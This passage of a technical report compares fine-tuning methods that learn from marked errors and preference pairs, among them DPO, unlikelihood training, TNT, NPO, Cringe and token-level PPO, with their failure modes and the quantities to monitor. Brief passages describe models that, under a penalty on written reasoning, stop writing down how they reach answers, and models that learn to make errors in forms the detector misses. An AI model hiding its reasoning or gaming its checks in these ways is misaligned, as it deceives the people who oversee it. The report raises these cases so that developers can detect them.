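where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and a developer can compute it by running the model over the data once. Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs at five levels of the score from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained on each group separately. In all three models, the higher the group's score, the further the chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely.

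In their safety experiment, this side effect made two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse fewer unsafe requests, although the training was meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and an automated judge marked refusals as preferred. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. A separate reward model picked the better one, and DPO then trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on new requests dropped by similar amounts.

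Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many projects, so displacement is probably harmless much of the time. It is most dangerous when the alternatives to a good answer include a very bad one, such as when the model should refuse a request or when a translation could reverse the meaning.

### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

The two outputs in a pair made from a marked error are often nearly identical, which helps locate the error but also makes the pair prone to displacement. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software, in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*. They made a faulty version of each correct call by introducing an error, such as a missing parameter. When they trained on these pairs with DPO,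 the updates became very weak, and the correct calls lost probability along with the faulty ones.

The main cause is the words after the error. Suppose both responses continue with the same word, and the model gives it a probability of 0.95 after the correct text and 0.80 after the error. DPO pushes the word's logit up in proportion to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 in the chosen response, and down in proportion to 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 in the rejected one. The two prefixes are almost the same, so their hidden vectors are too, and both pushes act on nearly the same prediction. The downward push is larger, so the word becomes less likely in both places. In a long shared ending, this happens at every token.

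Cutting both responses off at the end of the error, as Step-DPO does with reasoning steps, should remove this cause. For example, the shortened pair "Give me an example of" and "Give me a story about" has no shared ending to damage.

The evidence on how common the problem is is mixed. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO collapsed on their stepwise edits, but plain DPO worked well on Yu and colleagues' corrected image descriptions. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict displacement in ordinary preference data. Displacement depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses, and overlap in wording is only a rough sign of that. "No" and "Never" share no tokens, for example, and two refusals can use quite different words. A developer with pairs made from small edits should still treat them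 as high-risk and check the CHES score or the probability of the chosen responses.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

The most direct remedy is to leave out the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Filtering this way discards at least 85% of the comparisons, which is expensive if people made them. It is cheaper to avoid collecting such pairs, for instance by not asking annotators to choose between two refusals. With MQM marks, a developer can require a large difference in severity points within each pair.

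Adding a cross-entropy term on the chosen responses also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised the rates less than filtering did. It keeps all the data, but also trains the model to copy any mistakes in the chosen responses.

DPO-Positive, from the Smaug project, was designed for preference pairs whose responses differ by small edits. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as DPO with an added factor that keeps log-likelihoods high on such pairs. The added penalty applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. However, the developer has another strength to tune, and the penalty doesn't control which other responses gain probability.

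Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, make a smaller change to the loss. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(β × [log (P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) − f × log (P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))])

In plain DPO, the loss stays the same if both responses lose the same amount of log-probability. With f at 0.9, the same drop raises the loss, so training penalizes it. The drawback is that the loss also falls when both responses gain the same amount of log-probability, even though this does not separate them.

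Yang and colleagues checked how often this trade-off arises by comparing gradients on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In 71.4% of pairs, an update that lowered the rejected response's probability would also lower the chosen response's, so weakening that update helps the chosen response. In 81.7% of pairs, weakening it reduced the margin between the two responses. They recommend values of f close to 1, and found that the method could beat plain DPO on a chat benchmark and in direct comparisons of responses.

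Cui and colleagues switched to KTO, which gives good and bad examples separate weights. They argue that KTO raises the probability of the correct tokens, but this assumes that the good example has the larger weight. The two weights start out equal unless the developer sets them differently, so the protection depends on that setting. For ordinary preference data, Dutulescu and colleagues' results favour DPO.

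### Setting a target for the freed probability

DPO remedies rely on having a chosen response. With marked errors alone, a developer can specify a target using the model's own probabilities. This is the idea behind Targeted Negative Training (TNT), the method that keeps off-trajectory tokens in training. At a marked position, the target gives the bad token a probability of zero and scales up all the others in proportion:

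target(j) = P_original(j) / (1 − P_original(bad token))

The last column of the squeezing table is an example. Its distribution is closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence, than any other distribution that never produces the bad token. At unmarked positions, the target is the original distribution.

The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the model, in either the forward or reverse direction. Forward KL amounts to cross-entropy with a full probability distribution as the label. Reverse KL becomes very large when the model gives probability to a token that the target rules out, so Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi add 0.000001 to every target probability to keep it finite.

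On the first training step, the forward loss at a marked position has exactly the same gradient as the unlikelihood loss. After that, unlikelihood keeps raising the probability of whichever alternative is currently most probable, while the target in TNT stays fixed. So if "all" rises above 0.48 in the four-word example, the TNT loss pushes it back down.

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi tested this in 2024 on T5, the 220-million-parameter model from their search over penalty strengths. The table shows results for replies to online comments, using settings that cut the share of toxic replies by at least 75%. BLEU measures how much the replies overlap with the original model's replies in short word sequences, and a score of 100 means the text is identical.

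| Loss on marked tokens | Loss on unmarked tokens | BLEU | Identical replies (%) | Toxic replies (%) | Repeated words | Stray "??" tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | None | 100 | 100 | 8.2 | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | Cross-entropy | 13.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | Cross-entropy | 37.1 | 20.4 | 1.7 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted, forward | Cross-entropy | 33.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 36 | 1 |
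| Targeted, reverse | Cross-entropy | 39.2 | 22.9 | 1.9 | 23 | 1 |
| Targeted, reverse | Targeted, reverse | 56.0 | 35.1 | 1.4 | 34 | 3 |
| Targeted, reverse | Targeted, forward | 60.2 | 39.6 | 1.0 | 21 | 3 |
| Targeted, forward | Targeted, forward | 61.1 | 40.1 | 1.9 | 33 | 3 |

The "??" tokens appear because probability shifted to the wrong tokens. Replacing unlikelihood with a targeted loss on the marked tokens alone almost eliminates them but does little for similarity, which stays between 33.8 and 39.2. Similarity improves much more when the loss on unmarked tokens matches the original model's full distribution instead of using cross-entropy on the single token that appeared. A developer who wants to keep unlikelihood could therefore get part of the benefit by changing only the loss on unmarked text.

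Even the best version changed a lot. Only 8.2% of the original replies were toxic, but about 60% of replies came out different.

The results for news summaries were weaker. In the best-known comparison, with invented facts cut by at least 75%, unlikelihood training had a BLEU of 50.3 and produced 324 stray tokens, while TNT with a targeted loss on marked tokens alone had a BLEU of 49.2 and produced 67. TNT's text was cleaner but no closer to the original. In both tasks, the same automated detector marked the errors and judged the results, so some of the measured improvement could come from errors that the detector misses.

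Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi repeated the summary experiment on a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2. TNT offered the better trade-off when reducing invented facts by up to 50%, but the TNT methods could not easily go beyond that. Unlikelihood and negative likelihood could remove more and stay closer to the original, but they produced many more obvious disfluencies. TNT is therefore better suited to careful, partial corrections than to eliminating a fault. The results differed between the two models, both very small by 2026 standards, which is a reason to test TNT again before relying on it in a large model.

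TNT also needs the original model in memory and an extra pass through it at every step. Because it scales up the probability of every unmarked token, it can make an unmarked insult more likely. The developer can mark that insult later and train again, since the order in which tokens are removed doesn't affect the target.

### Penalties that fade, and the claim that gradients explode

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) takes a different approach to the runaway push of negative likelihood. The method, NPO, was built for *unlearning*, which means making a model forget particular text, such as private information. Models trained for this with negative likelihood tend to collapse. NPO takes the DPO loss and drops the chosen response, which leaves

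loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log [P(bad) / P_ref(bad)])

Up to a constant, NPO's loss is the one Gunjal and colleagues had applied to inaccurate segments of image descriptions. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the loss having a lower bound for any finite β above zero. When β is low, though, the downward push fades only slowly, as with Gunjal and colleagues' segments. NPO also has no target for the freed probability, so it limits how long squeezing lasts but doesn't change its direction.

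The opposite worry is that unlikelihood pushes too hard on text the model is sure of. As a token's probability approaches 1, the unlikelihood loss grows without limit, but its gradients on the logits stay bounded. *Negative Self-Distillation* (September 2026) warns, like Mu and colleagues, that the gradients explode, although its own appendix derives the bounded gradient for the penalised token.

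Two real problems can look like an explosion. The first is rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so computing log(1 − p) directly gives an infinite loss and an undefined gradient. Computing this term in 32-bit precision and keeping 1 − p above a small minimum avoids the problem. The second is that a long response can contain hundreds of confident tokens, and the pushes on them can add up to a very large one.

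*Negative Self-Distillation* deals with confident tokens in two ways. The method trains a model on its own solutions to maths problems, without any correct answers. A frozen copy of the model rates each token twice, once normally and once under a prompt that encourages careless reasoning. The *gate* G is the amount by which the careless prompt raises the token's probability, or zero if it doesn't. This resembles CUT's comparison of real criticism with false praise. The penalty is then

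loss = G / (2 − p)

which never exceeds G. Its gradient on the token's logit is G × p(1 − p)/(2 − p)². This is largest, at G/8, when p is two thirds, and falls to about 0.01 × G when p is 0.99, where plain unlikelihood with the same gate would push with 0.99 × G. Confident tokens such as punctuation therefore hardly move. So do errors that the model is sure of, which a developer with reliable human marks would want to correct.

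Across seven maths benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy by 2.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 7.5 for a 4-billion one and 6.0 for an 8-billion one. The evidence that the gate finds flawed reasoning is weaker. On average, it still gave purely stylistic tokens 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as tokens that mattered to the task. Replacing the careless prompt with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage also gave competitive results. Some of the benefit seems not to depend on penalising the right tokens, as with Welleck and colleagues' random penalties.

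Limiting the penalty wasn't enough to keep training stable. The full method also includes a term that holds the model close to its original probabilities. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model drifted and training collapsed at around step 120. The bounded gradient limits the size of each step, but many small steps in a bad direction can still ruin a model. Any run that relies heavily on penalties needs something to keep the rest of the model stable, such as cross-entropy on good text, a KL term or a full target as in TNT.

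### Early and late in training

Squeezing describes what a single penalty does at one moment, but in a real run the penalty acts together with other terms on a model that keeps changing. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of the two halves of the DPO loss with a technique called *endpoint probing*. They take the responses that the model writes at the end of training, return to earlier checkpoints and calculate whether each half of the loss was making those responses more or less likely at the time.

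NPO's penalty alone moved two small Llama models steadily towards their final responses. So a penalty can move a model in a consistent direction even without a target, though that direction is not necessarily a good one.

DPO gave more complicated results when Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. On new prompts from the same dataset, raising the probability of chosen responses accounted for most of Pythia's movement towards its final responses, and lowering the probability of rejected ones had no clear effect. On prompts from another dataset about similar tasks, raising the chosen responses at first moved both models towards their final responses, while lowering the rejected ones moved them away. Later in training, lowering the rejected responses moved the models towards their final responses, and raising the chosen ones opposed that movement.

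Removing the term for the rejected response early in training, or the term for the chosen response late in training, lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues then gradually shifted weight from the chosen term to the rejected term during training, which beat standard DPO on the models they tested. The two results are somewhat hard to reconcile, since the schedule reduces the same terms whose removal did harm. The schedule may help because the change is gradual, or because it gives extra weight to the other term.

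Endpoint probing compares each update with what the model ended up writing, not with what it should have written, so a high score isn't evidence of quality. Wang and colleagues also didn't test penalties on marked spans. Still, their results are a reason not to choose a penalty strength from the first few hundred steps alone, because the same term can have a different effect by the end of the run.

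### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a penalty on that text could train a model to leave out what it is actually doing. If an annotator highlights "I'll just guess the last step" and training lowers its probability, the model may stop guessing or may only stop writing that it guesses, and the loss falls either way. It is safer to mark errors in the final answer and leave the reasoning out of the loss. *Negative Self-Distillation* penalises tokens in written solutions, and its models were more accurate afterwards and wrote words such as "Wait" more often, but neither result establishes that the written steps still match how the model reached its answer.

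### What to monitor during training

The training loss can improve through nearly all of these failures, so a developer needs other measurements, starting before the first update.

The most important quantity to monitor in DPO is the log-probability of the chosen responses on pairs held out from training. Most training code reports the margin between chosen and rejected responses, which can grow while both become less likely, so it is better to plot their log-probabilities separately. If the chosen responses become less likely, the developer should check what the model now writes instead. Paraphrases of the chosen responses are harmless, but if the model writes opposite answers, the developer should stop the run and remove the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are most similar.

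For marked errors, the equivalent is the probability of the marked text and the words that now rank first at those positions. Once a marked word has dropped below about 1%, pushing it down further gains little and adds probability to the top-ranked word, so the developer can drop that mark from the loss. A marked word that stays likely may be one that other annotators accepted, or part of a long span on which the span penalty has almost no effect.

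Repeated words and stray tokens are easy to count, but the counts must come from text the model generates, because a model can assign sensible probabilities to existing text and still write badly. The counts are comparable across checkpoints if the model replies to the same few hundred prompts at each one and always picks the most likely token. The original model's counts are the baseline, since T5 already produced a few "??" tokens before any penalty.

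Similarity to the original outputs is most informative on prompts where the original model made no marked error, because changes on other prompts may be the corrections the developer wanted. BLEU is enough to detect a sudden change, but a person has to read some of the changed replies to tell whether they are worse. A person or detector that didn't supply the marks also has to check for remaining errors. Otherwise, a model that has learned to make its mistakes in a form the original detector misses will appear to have stopped making them.

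## Which works better: the direct comparisons

Experiments comparing unlikelihood-type training with DPO disagree about which works better. The methods often learned from different information, so interpreting each result requires knowing what the feedback marked, who wrote the text, and whether the model had good examples to imitate.

### Error marks against pairs made from them

Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing the methods directly. They trained translation models with 602 million parameters on translations that other systems had entered in the WMT contest, about 28,000 for English–German and 31,000 for Chinese–English, all with MQM marks. Every method used the same translations. SFT trained the model to imitate all of them, including the errors, while TWA used the marks and DPO used pairs built from the severity totals. The scores below are from MetricX, an automatic metric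 that estimates a translation's error points, so lower is better.

| Training | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| TWA | 2.944 | 4.091 |
| DPO | 3.792 | 4.072 |
| SFT | 3.573 | 4.253 |

TWA clearly beat DPO in English–German, where DPO did worse than copying everything. In Chinese–English, TWA and DPO scored within 0.02 points of each other on MetricX, but DPO scored much lower than TWA on COMET, another automatic metric.

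DPO may have scored lower than SFT because it teaches less by imitation. A small model can probably learn a lot by copying contest systems, and both SFT and TWA train it to do so. DPO trains it only to favor one translation over another. A middling translation is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so its effects on the model largely cancel, and the model learns little of the good wording that the contest systems shared. Some of TWA's lead over DPO may therefore come from imitation. TWA's lead over SFT, which was 0.63 points in English–German and 0.16 in Chinese–English, is better evidence that the error marks help, because both methods imitate.

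DPO with a cross-entropy term on the chosen translations would be a stronger baseline for TWA. The result might also change with on-policy data. TWA would lose the advantage it gets from copying translations, since a model gains little from copying its own, and DPO's pairs would cover errors the model actually makes. But the unlikelihood penalty would also have more effect, since it acts most strongly on words the model is likely to write.

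Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of building the preference pairs but only one value of β. That could matter a great deal, because plain DPO was very sensitive to β in Dutulescu and colleagues' experiments.

Both metrics were automatic, and MetricX's developers had trained it on the same annotations. This overlap may have helped DPO more than TWA, because DPO learned to rank translations by their total error points, which is what MetricX predicts. That would fit the Chinese–English result, where DPO scored well on MetricX and poorly on COMET.

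The experiment can't show how best to spend a feedback budget, because the preference pairs were derived from the MQM marks at no extra cost. The 28,000 English–German translations yielded at most about 130,000 pairs. A developer who wanted only preferences would buy something cheaper than MQM marks. If an overall score costs a tenth as much, the low end of Kocmi and colleagues' estimate, the same money would pay for scores on 280,000 translations. Each score would be less reliable, but DPO might still do better with ten times as much text, a possibility Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

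### Written criticisms against rewritten answers

CUT, which uses a written criticism to find the wrong tokens, had a much larger lead over DPO. Xu and colleagues trained two 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, one with chat training and one without, on 1,317 flawed answers and their criticisms. To make pairs for DPO, they had each model rewrite the answers using the criticism, then treated the rewrite as chosen and the original as rejected. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model. In a separate experiment, they used 10,827 summaries with criticisms and measured word overlap with reference summaries.

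| Training | AlpacaEval, base model | AlpacaEval, chat model | Summaries, base model | Summaries, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 81.09 | 10.87 | 23.44 |
| SFT on the originals, each followed by its criticism | 7.11 | 33.21 | 38.51 | 38.46 |
| SFT on the rewrites | 4.01 | 79.31 | 25.44 | 34.66 |
| DPO, rewrite over original | 3.11 | 83.22 | 10.77 | 28.18 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 90.73 | 39.89 | 40.12 |

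With the base model, CUT led DPO by 58 points on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues suggest that poor rewrites caused the gap, since a model without chat training is bad at following an instruction to improve an answer. The third row supports this explanation. SFT on the same rewrites scored only 4.01, so the model could learn little from the "chosen" answers.

The chat model probably wrote better rewrites, and with it CUT's lead over DPO fell to 7.5 points. CUT raised the model's win rate by 9.6 points and DPO raised it by 2.1. The lead fell partly because the chat model already won 81% of its comparisons before training, which left less room to improve.

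Weak rewrites can't be the whole explanation, though. In the summary experiment, SFT on the base model's rewrites raised the score by almost 15 points, so they were worth learning from, but DPO on the same rewrites didn't change it. As in translation, the model seems to have needed examples to copy. SFT on the original summaries came within 1.4 points of CUT, so the penalty can account for little of CUT's gain. On AlpacaEval, the same kind of SFT was far behind CUT, probably because the summary data included satisfactory responses, while all 1,317 answers in the other set were flawed, and marking errors helps most when there is no clean text to imitate.

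Some of CUT's lead may come from style, since model judges tend to favour longer answers. When asked how the US states got their names, the DPO model gave two examples, while the CUT model wrote a numbered list of all fifty. When asked for help with handwriting, the DPO model asked what the user wanted to work on, while the CUT model gave a list of tips. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, where longer answers can't help, the chat models averaged 61.47 with CUT and 61.34 with DPO, although Xu and colleagues think such tests suit DPO because it also learns by ranking.

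Another comparison didn't depend on rewrites. It used 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with four responses that GPT-4 had already scored. DPO trained on every pair with different scores, up to six per prompt, and CUT trained on criticisms of the same responses. CUT scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, by 37.5 points from one starting model and 23.0 from another. The chat model scored 81.09 before this training. Because the maximum score is 100, even the smaller gap means DPO scored at most 77, so it made the chat model worse. DPO usually improves instruction-following, so the settings used here were probably not its best.

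CUT and DPO also trained on different information, because CUT used new, more critical comments from GPT-4 while DPO used the old scores. CUT did worse with the original comments, which shows that precise criticism helps, but the comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

On-policy text made little difference to CUT. Training on criticisms of the chat model's own answers, 1,000 per round, gave an AlpacaEval score of 89.75 after one round and 91.68 after four, compared with 90.73 from the 1,317 existing criticisms. The strength of the starting model mattered more. CUT raised the AlpacaEval score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 71.40 to 86.94, but it raised the 70-billion-parameter version only from 92.70 to 93.04 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 only from 93.79 to 94.09. Scores that high leave little room for improvement on AlpacaEval, but Llama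 3's TruthfulQA score also barely rose, from 51.65 to 51.82. The large gains on older models are therefore a poor guide to how much CUT would improve a current one.

### Good and bad labels against pairs

Preference pairs usually work better when the labels cover whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline called "unlikelihood" in the original DPO experiments. When they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, DPO got more reward than this baseline at the same distance from the reference model. They left the baseline out of their summary and dialogue experiments because its output was mostly meaningless. One of its summaries of a Reddit post consists of "girl" followed by "when" over and over.

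That baseline was what this report calls negative likelihood, and Rafailov and colleagues blame the unconstrained minimisation for the result. The result is a good reason not to put an unbounded penalty on whole responses, but it isn't evidence against TWA or CUT, which use −log(1 − p) on selected words.

Even the bounded penalty has better relatives. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, introduced a loss that gives the model a specific alternative to each bad token. It draws the alternative at random from the tokens that the model currently rates highest, in proportion to their probabilities. If s is a token's logit, the loss is

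log(1 + e^(s_bad − s_alternative))

This lowers the bad token's logit and raises the alternative's by the same amount, p_bad/(p_bad + p_alternative). In the four-word example with "all" wrong, the draw picks "the" 59% of the time, and a step of size 1 then lowers the logit of "all" and raises that of "the" by 0.57. The draw picks the right word, "that", only 15% of the time. So the Cringe loss, like unlikelihood, mostly promotes tokens that already had high probability. But it can directly raise only highly ranked tokens, which should help prevent stray symbols like the "??" tokens that unlikelihood produced in T5.

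After one round of Cringe training, a 400-million-parameter chatbot gave safe replies to 94.5% of toxic messages, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 59.4% without either. The gap in avoiding contradictions was smaller, at 95.3% for Cringe and 92.3% for unlikelihood. Repeating Cringe training on the chatbot's own replies raised the share of safe replies to 99.9%. The same classifier was used to label those replies and to score the final result, although the method also ranked well when measured with a separate toxicity tool.

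Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, then tested what pairing adds. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and used human comparisons of responses to 10,000 instructions. *Binary Cringe* treats each chosen response as good and each rejected one as bad. *Pairwise Cringe* applies the same loss but multiplies it by

σ((b − M)/τ)

where M is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and b and τ are settings. Like the weight in DPO, this factor shrinks as the model separates a pair, but it needs no reference model. For the second round, the trained model wrote new responses and a reward model ranked them. The table gives win rates against DaVinci003 on 805 prompts, averaged over three runs. SFT alone scored 36.7.

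| Training | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Cringe | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0 | 54.7 |

Binary and Pairwise Cringe trained on the same responses with the same penalty, so the 6-point gap after one round is unusually clean evidence for pairing. But the gap probably overstates the weakness of good-or-bad labels, because a rejected response may only be worse than its partner, and Binary Cringe penalizes it even if it was good. Annotators who judged each response separately would have supplied better labels.

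The paper's headline comparison, 54.7 for Pairwise Cringe and 50.2 for DPO, is between two rounds of Pairwise Cringe training and one round of DPO. When both methods get the same number of rounds, Pairwise Cringe leads by 1.8 or 1.1 points, depending on the number of rounds. Those leads are too small to mean much on 805 prompts.

In a second task, reducing repetition in GPT-2 Medium, the simple penalty (Binary Cringe) removed the fault at least as well as pairing (Pairwise Cringe), but pairing better preserved the rest of the text. After one round, Binary Cringe had cut repeated three-word sequences per response from 15.2 to 1.2, and Pairwise Cringe had cut them to 1.4. Overlap with human text fell from 0.117 to 0.113 with Binary Cringe but rose to 0.124 with Pairwise Cringe.

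### Location and pairing as separate choices

The results look less contradictory in a grid.

| | Judged good or bad by itself | Judged against an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole response** | Rafailov and colleagues' baseline, Binary Cringe | DPO, Pairwise Cringe |
| **Marked part** | TWA, CUT | Dense DPO, pairs made from marked edits |

In the top row, preference pairs work better, probably because much of the misplaced penalty on good words cancels out between the chosen and rejected responses. Marking the errors makes this cancellation less necessary because it keeps the penalty off most of the good words. Knowing where the errors are helps in both columns. CUT failed to converge without its token selection, and CH-Wang and colleagues got better results from marked spans than from A/B choices.

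TWA (bottom left of the grid) and DPO (top right) differ both in whether the errors are marked and in whether the model is given an alternative. TWA's win in English–German is therefore compatible with Pairwise Cringe's win over Binary Cringe, because knowing where the errors were may have helped more than having an alternative, even though an alternative also helps. For someone who already has marks, the most useful comparison would be between the two methods in the bottom row, penalising the marked words alone and pairing them with corrections.

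### The same marks as rewards

Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner test of whether it helps to tell the model where its errors are. In *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the model writes a response, another model scores it, and training raises the probability of text that scored better than expected. The score can apply to the whole response or to each token. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used the automatic detector xCOMET to mark errors in the model's translations. One version of PPO rewarded each token according to the severity of its mark, and another averaged those rewards into one score for the whole translation. They also trained with CPO, a variant of DPO, on pairs that xCOMET had ranked. The table gives COMET scores for English–German on the 2024 contest texts, where higher is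 better.

| Training | NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | Tower, 7 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30 | 71.80 | 54.84 |
| SFT | 65.20 | 72.18 | 69.86 |
| CPO on pairs | 64.70 | 70.65 | 69.22 |
| PPO, one score per translation | 65.40 | 72.41 | 70.39 |
| PPO, a reward for each token | 66.43 | 74.66 | 71.12 |

Token-level PPO beat CPO by 1.7, 4.0 and 1.9 points on the three models. Sentence-level PPO, which differs only in that its reward leaves out the location of the errors, scored 1.0, 2.3 and 0.7 points below token-level PPO. The rest of the lead is the gap between sentence-level PPO and CPO, both of which learn from judgments of whole translations. PPO keeps training on new translations from the model itself, so some of its lead probably comes from on-policy training rather than from using marked errors instead of preference pairs.

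xCOMET and COMET are closely related, so a model could learn to please both without translating better. Human judges gave a more mixed result. Two professional translators scored 200 mostly short translations by the NLLB models from 0 to 100. One gave token-level PPO 66.9 and sentence-level PPO 66.8, and the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. Both translators put CPO last, at 59.5 and 53.2, below SFT. On longer texts translated by Tower, human scores favoured token-level rewards by 2.3 points, and the gap was clearest for the longest texts. This is what one would expect if location matters most when there is a lot of correct text around each error.

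The size of each reward mattered more than whether it applied to tokens or sentences. In a test with NLLB on English–French, Ramos and colleagues varied the reward for a correct token and for minor, major and critical errors.

| Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
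| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

SFT scored 86.01, so only the first set of rewards improved on it. The second row, which follows the usual MQM penalties, gave no benefit. Ramos and colleagues attribute the first row's success to its gradual steps, but the third row has steps of the same sizes and didn't help. The first row differs in that its largest step is between correct words and minor errors, and every token receives some reward. Either difference could explain the result. MQM points were designed for grading translations and may not make good training weights. TWA, which uses them with a different loss, may be improvable too.

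### Results from code

Recent work on code has mostly used preference pairs that show where the error is (the bottom right of the grid). *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) explains why. Developers often make pairs by running a model's programs against tests. A failing program may differ from a passing one only in a single expression or if-block, so DPO also penalises a lot of correct code in the failing program.

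*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a loss that trains on the whole passing program but penalizes only the tokens responsible for the fault in the failing one. *Focused-DPO* (2025) concentrates on the parts of a program where errors are most likely, and it beat Step-DPO and another token-level variant of DPO. It also improved a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder model that had already been trained with DPO on 93,000 samples until it stopped improving.

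Research on secure code generation offers a rare comparison of the two approaches when both target specific tokens. The earlier method, SafeCoder, applies an unlikelihood penalty to the tokens that make a program insecure. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) instead uses a preference loss that concentrates on such tokens and contrasts them with a secure version. This method beat SafeCoder in every combination of model and test. The result suggests that marked errors are more useful with a correction attached, as the mathematics of the unlikelihood loss would predict. Some of the gain came from the paper's new training set, since plain SFT on its secure programs alone reduced the number of insecure files by roughly 5% to 25%.

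All these models are small by the standards of late 2026. CH-Wang and colleagues, who used an 8-billion-parameter model, say they don't know whether their method would improve a frontier model, and this is also unknown for the other methods here. The table lists the main comparisons and the most important reason to doubt each.

| Study | Feedback | Model | Who wrote the text | Better result | Main confound |
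|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MQM marks, or pairs made from them | 602-million-parameter translation model | Other systems | TWA in English–German; metrics disagree in Chinese–English | TWA also imitates good text, and DPO had one β |
| Xu and colleagues, CUT | 1,317 criticisms | Llama 2 13B, base and chat | Existing answers, plus the model's rewrites for DPO | CUT | Poor rewrites, especially from the base model |
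| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Criticisms or scores from GPT-4 | Two starting models | Other models | CUT | New criticisms for CUT, old scores for DPO |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pairs | GPT-2 Large | The model itself | DPO | The baseline was negative likelihood |
| Xu, Lee and colleagues | Human preference pairs | Llama 7B | A public dataset, then the model itself | Pairwise Cringe and DPO over Binary Cringe | Rejected responses counted as bad |
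| Ramos and colleagues | Automatic error marks | 1.3 to 9 billion parameters | Mostly the model itself | Token rewards over CPO | PPO also trains on fresh text |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Human marks turned into pairs, or A/B choices | Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | Pairs from marks | Rewriting might help without the marks |
| *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* | Pairs of secure and insecure code | Models trainable on four 48 GB graphics cards | A new dataset from a stronger model | Localised pairs over SafeCoder | The new dataset |

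## Penalising bad text or leaving it out

Training only on the text around an error is simpler than penalising the error and avoids most of the side effects, so a penalty is worth using only if it has some further benefit. The table applies the main options to the translation "Give me a story about a blessing in disguise", in which "a story about" and "disguise" are wrong. It starts with the option that uses bad text least.

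| Treatment | Words the model learns to write | Words the model learns to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out the whole example | None | None |
| Keep only the text before the first error | Give me | None |
| Mask the marked words | Give me; a blessing in | None |
| Penalise the marked words | Give me; a blessing in (TWA leaves out the second phrase) | a story about; disguise |
| Label the errors as bad and train on everything | All of them, but the wrong ones only after the label | None |

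### What each part of TWA adds

TWA both penalises errors and leaves text out. Zhang and colleagues measured each part's effect by starting from SFT on all the contest translations and adding the parts one at a time. Lower MetricX scores are better. Each share is the fraction of the total improvement from SFT to full TWA that came from that step.

| Training | English–German | Share of gain | Chinese–English | Share of gain |
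|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 3.573 | – | 4.253 | – |
| Errors masked | 3.488 | 14% | 4.120 | 82% |
| Errors penalised | 3.325 | 26% | 4.088 | 20% |
| Unmarked text after the first error dropped (full TWA) | 2.944 | 61% | 4.091 | −2% |

Most of the gain came from leaving text out. In English–German, masking the errors and dropping the later text produced about three quarters of the gain, the penalty produced the rest, and all three effects were statistically significant. In Chinese–English, only masking made a significant difference on MetricX, and dropping the later text significantly worsened the COMET score.

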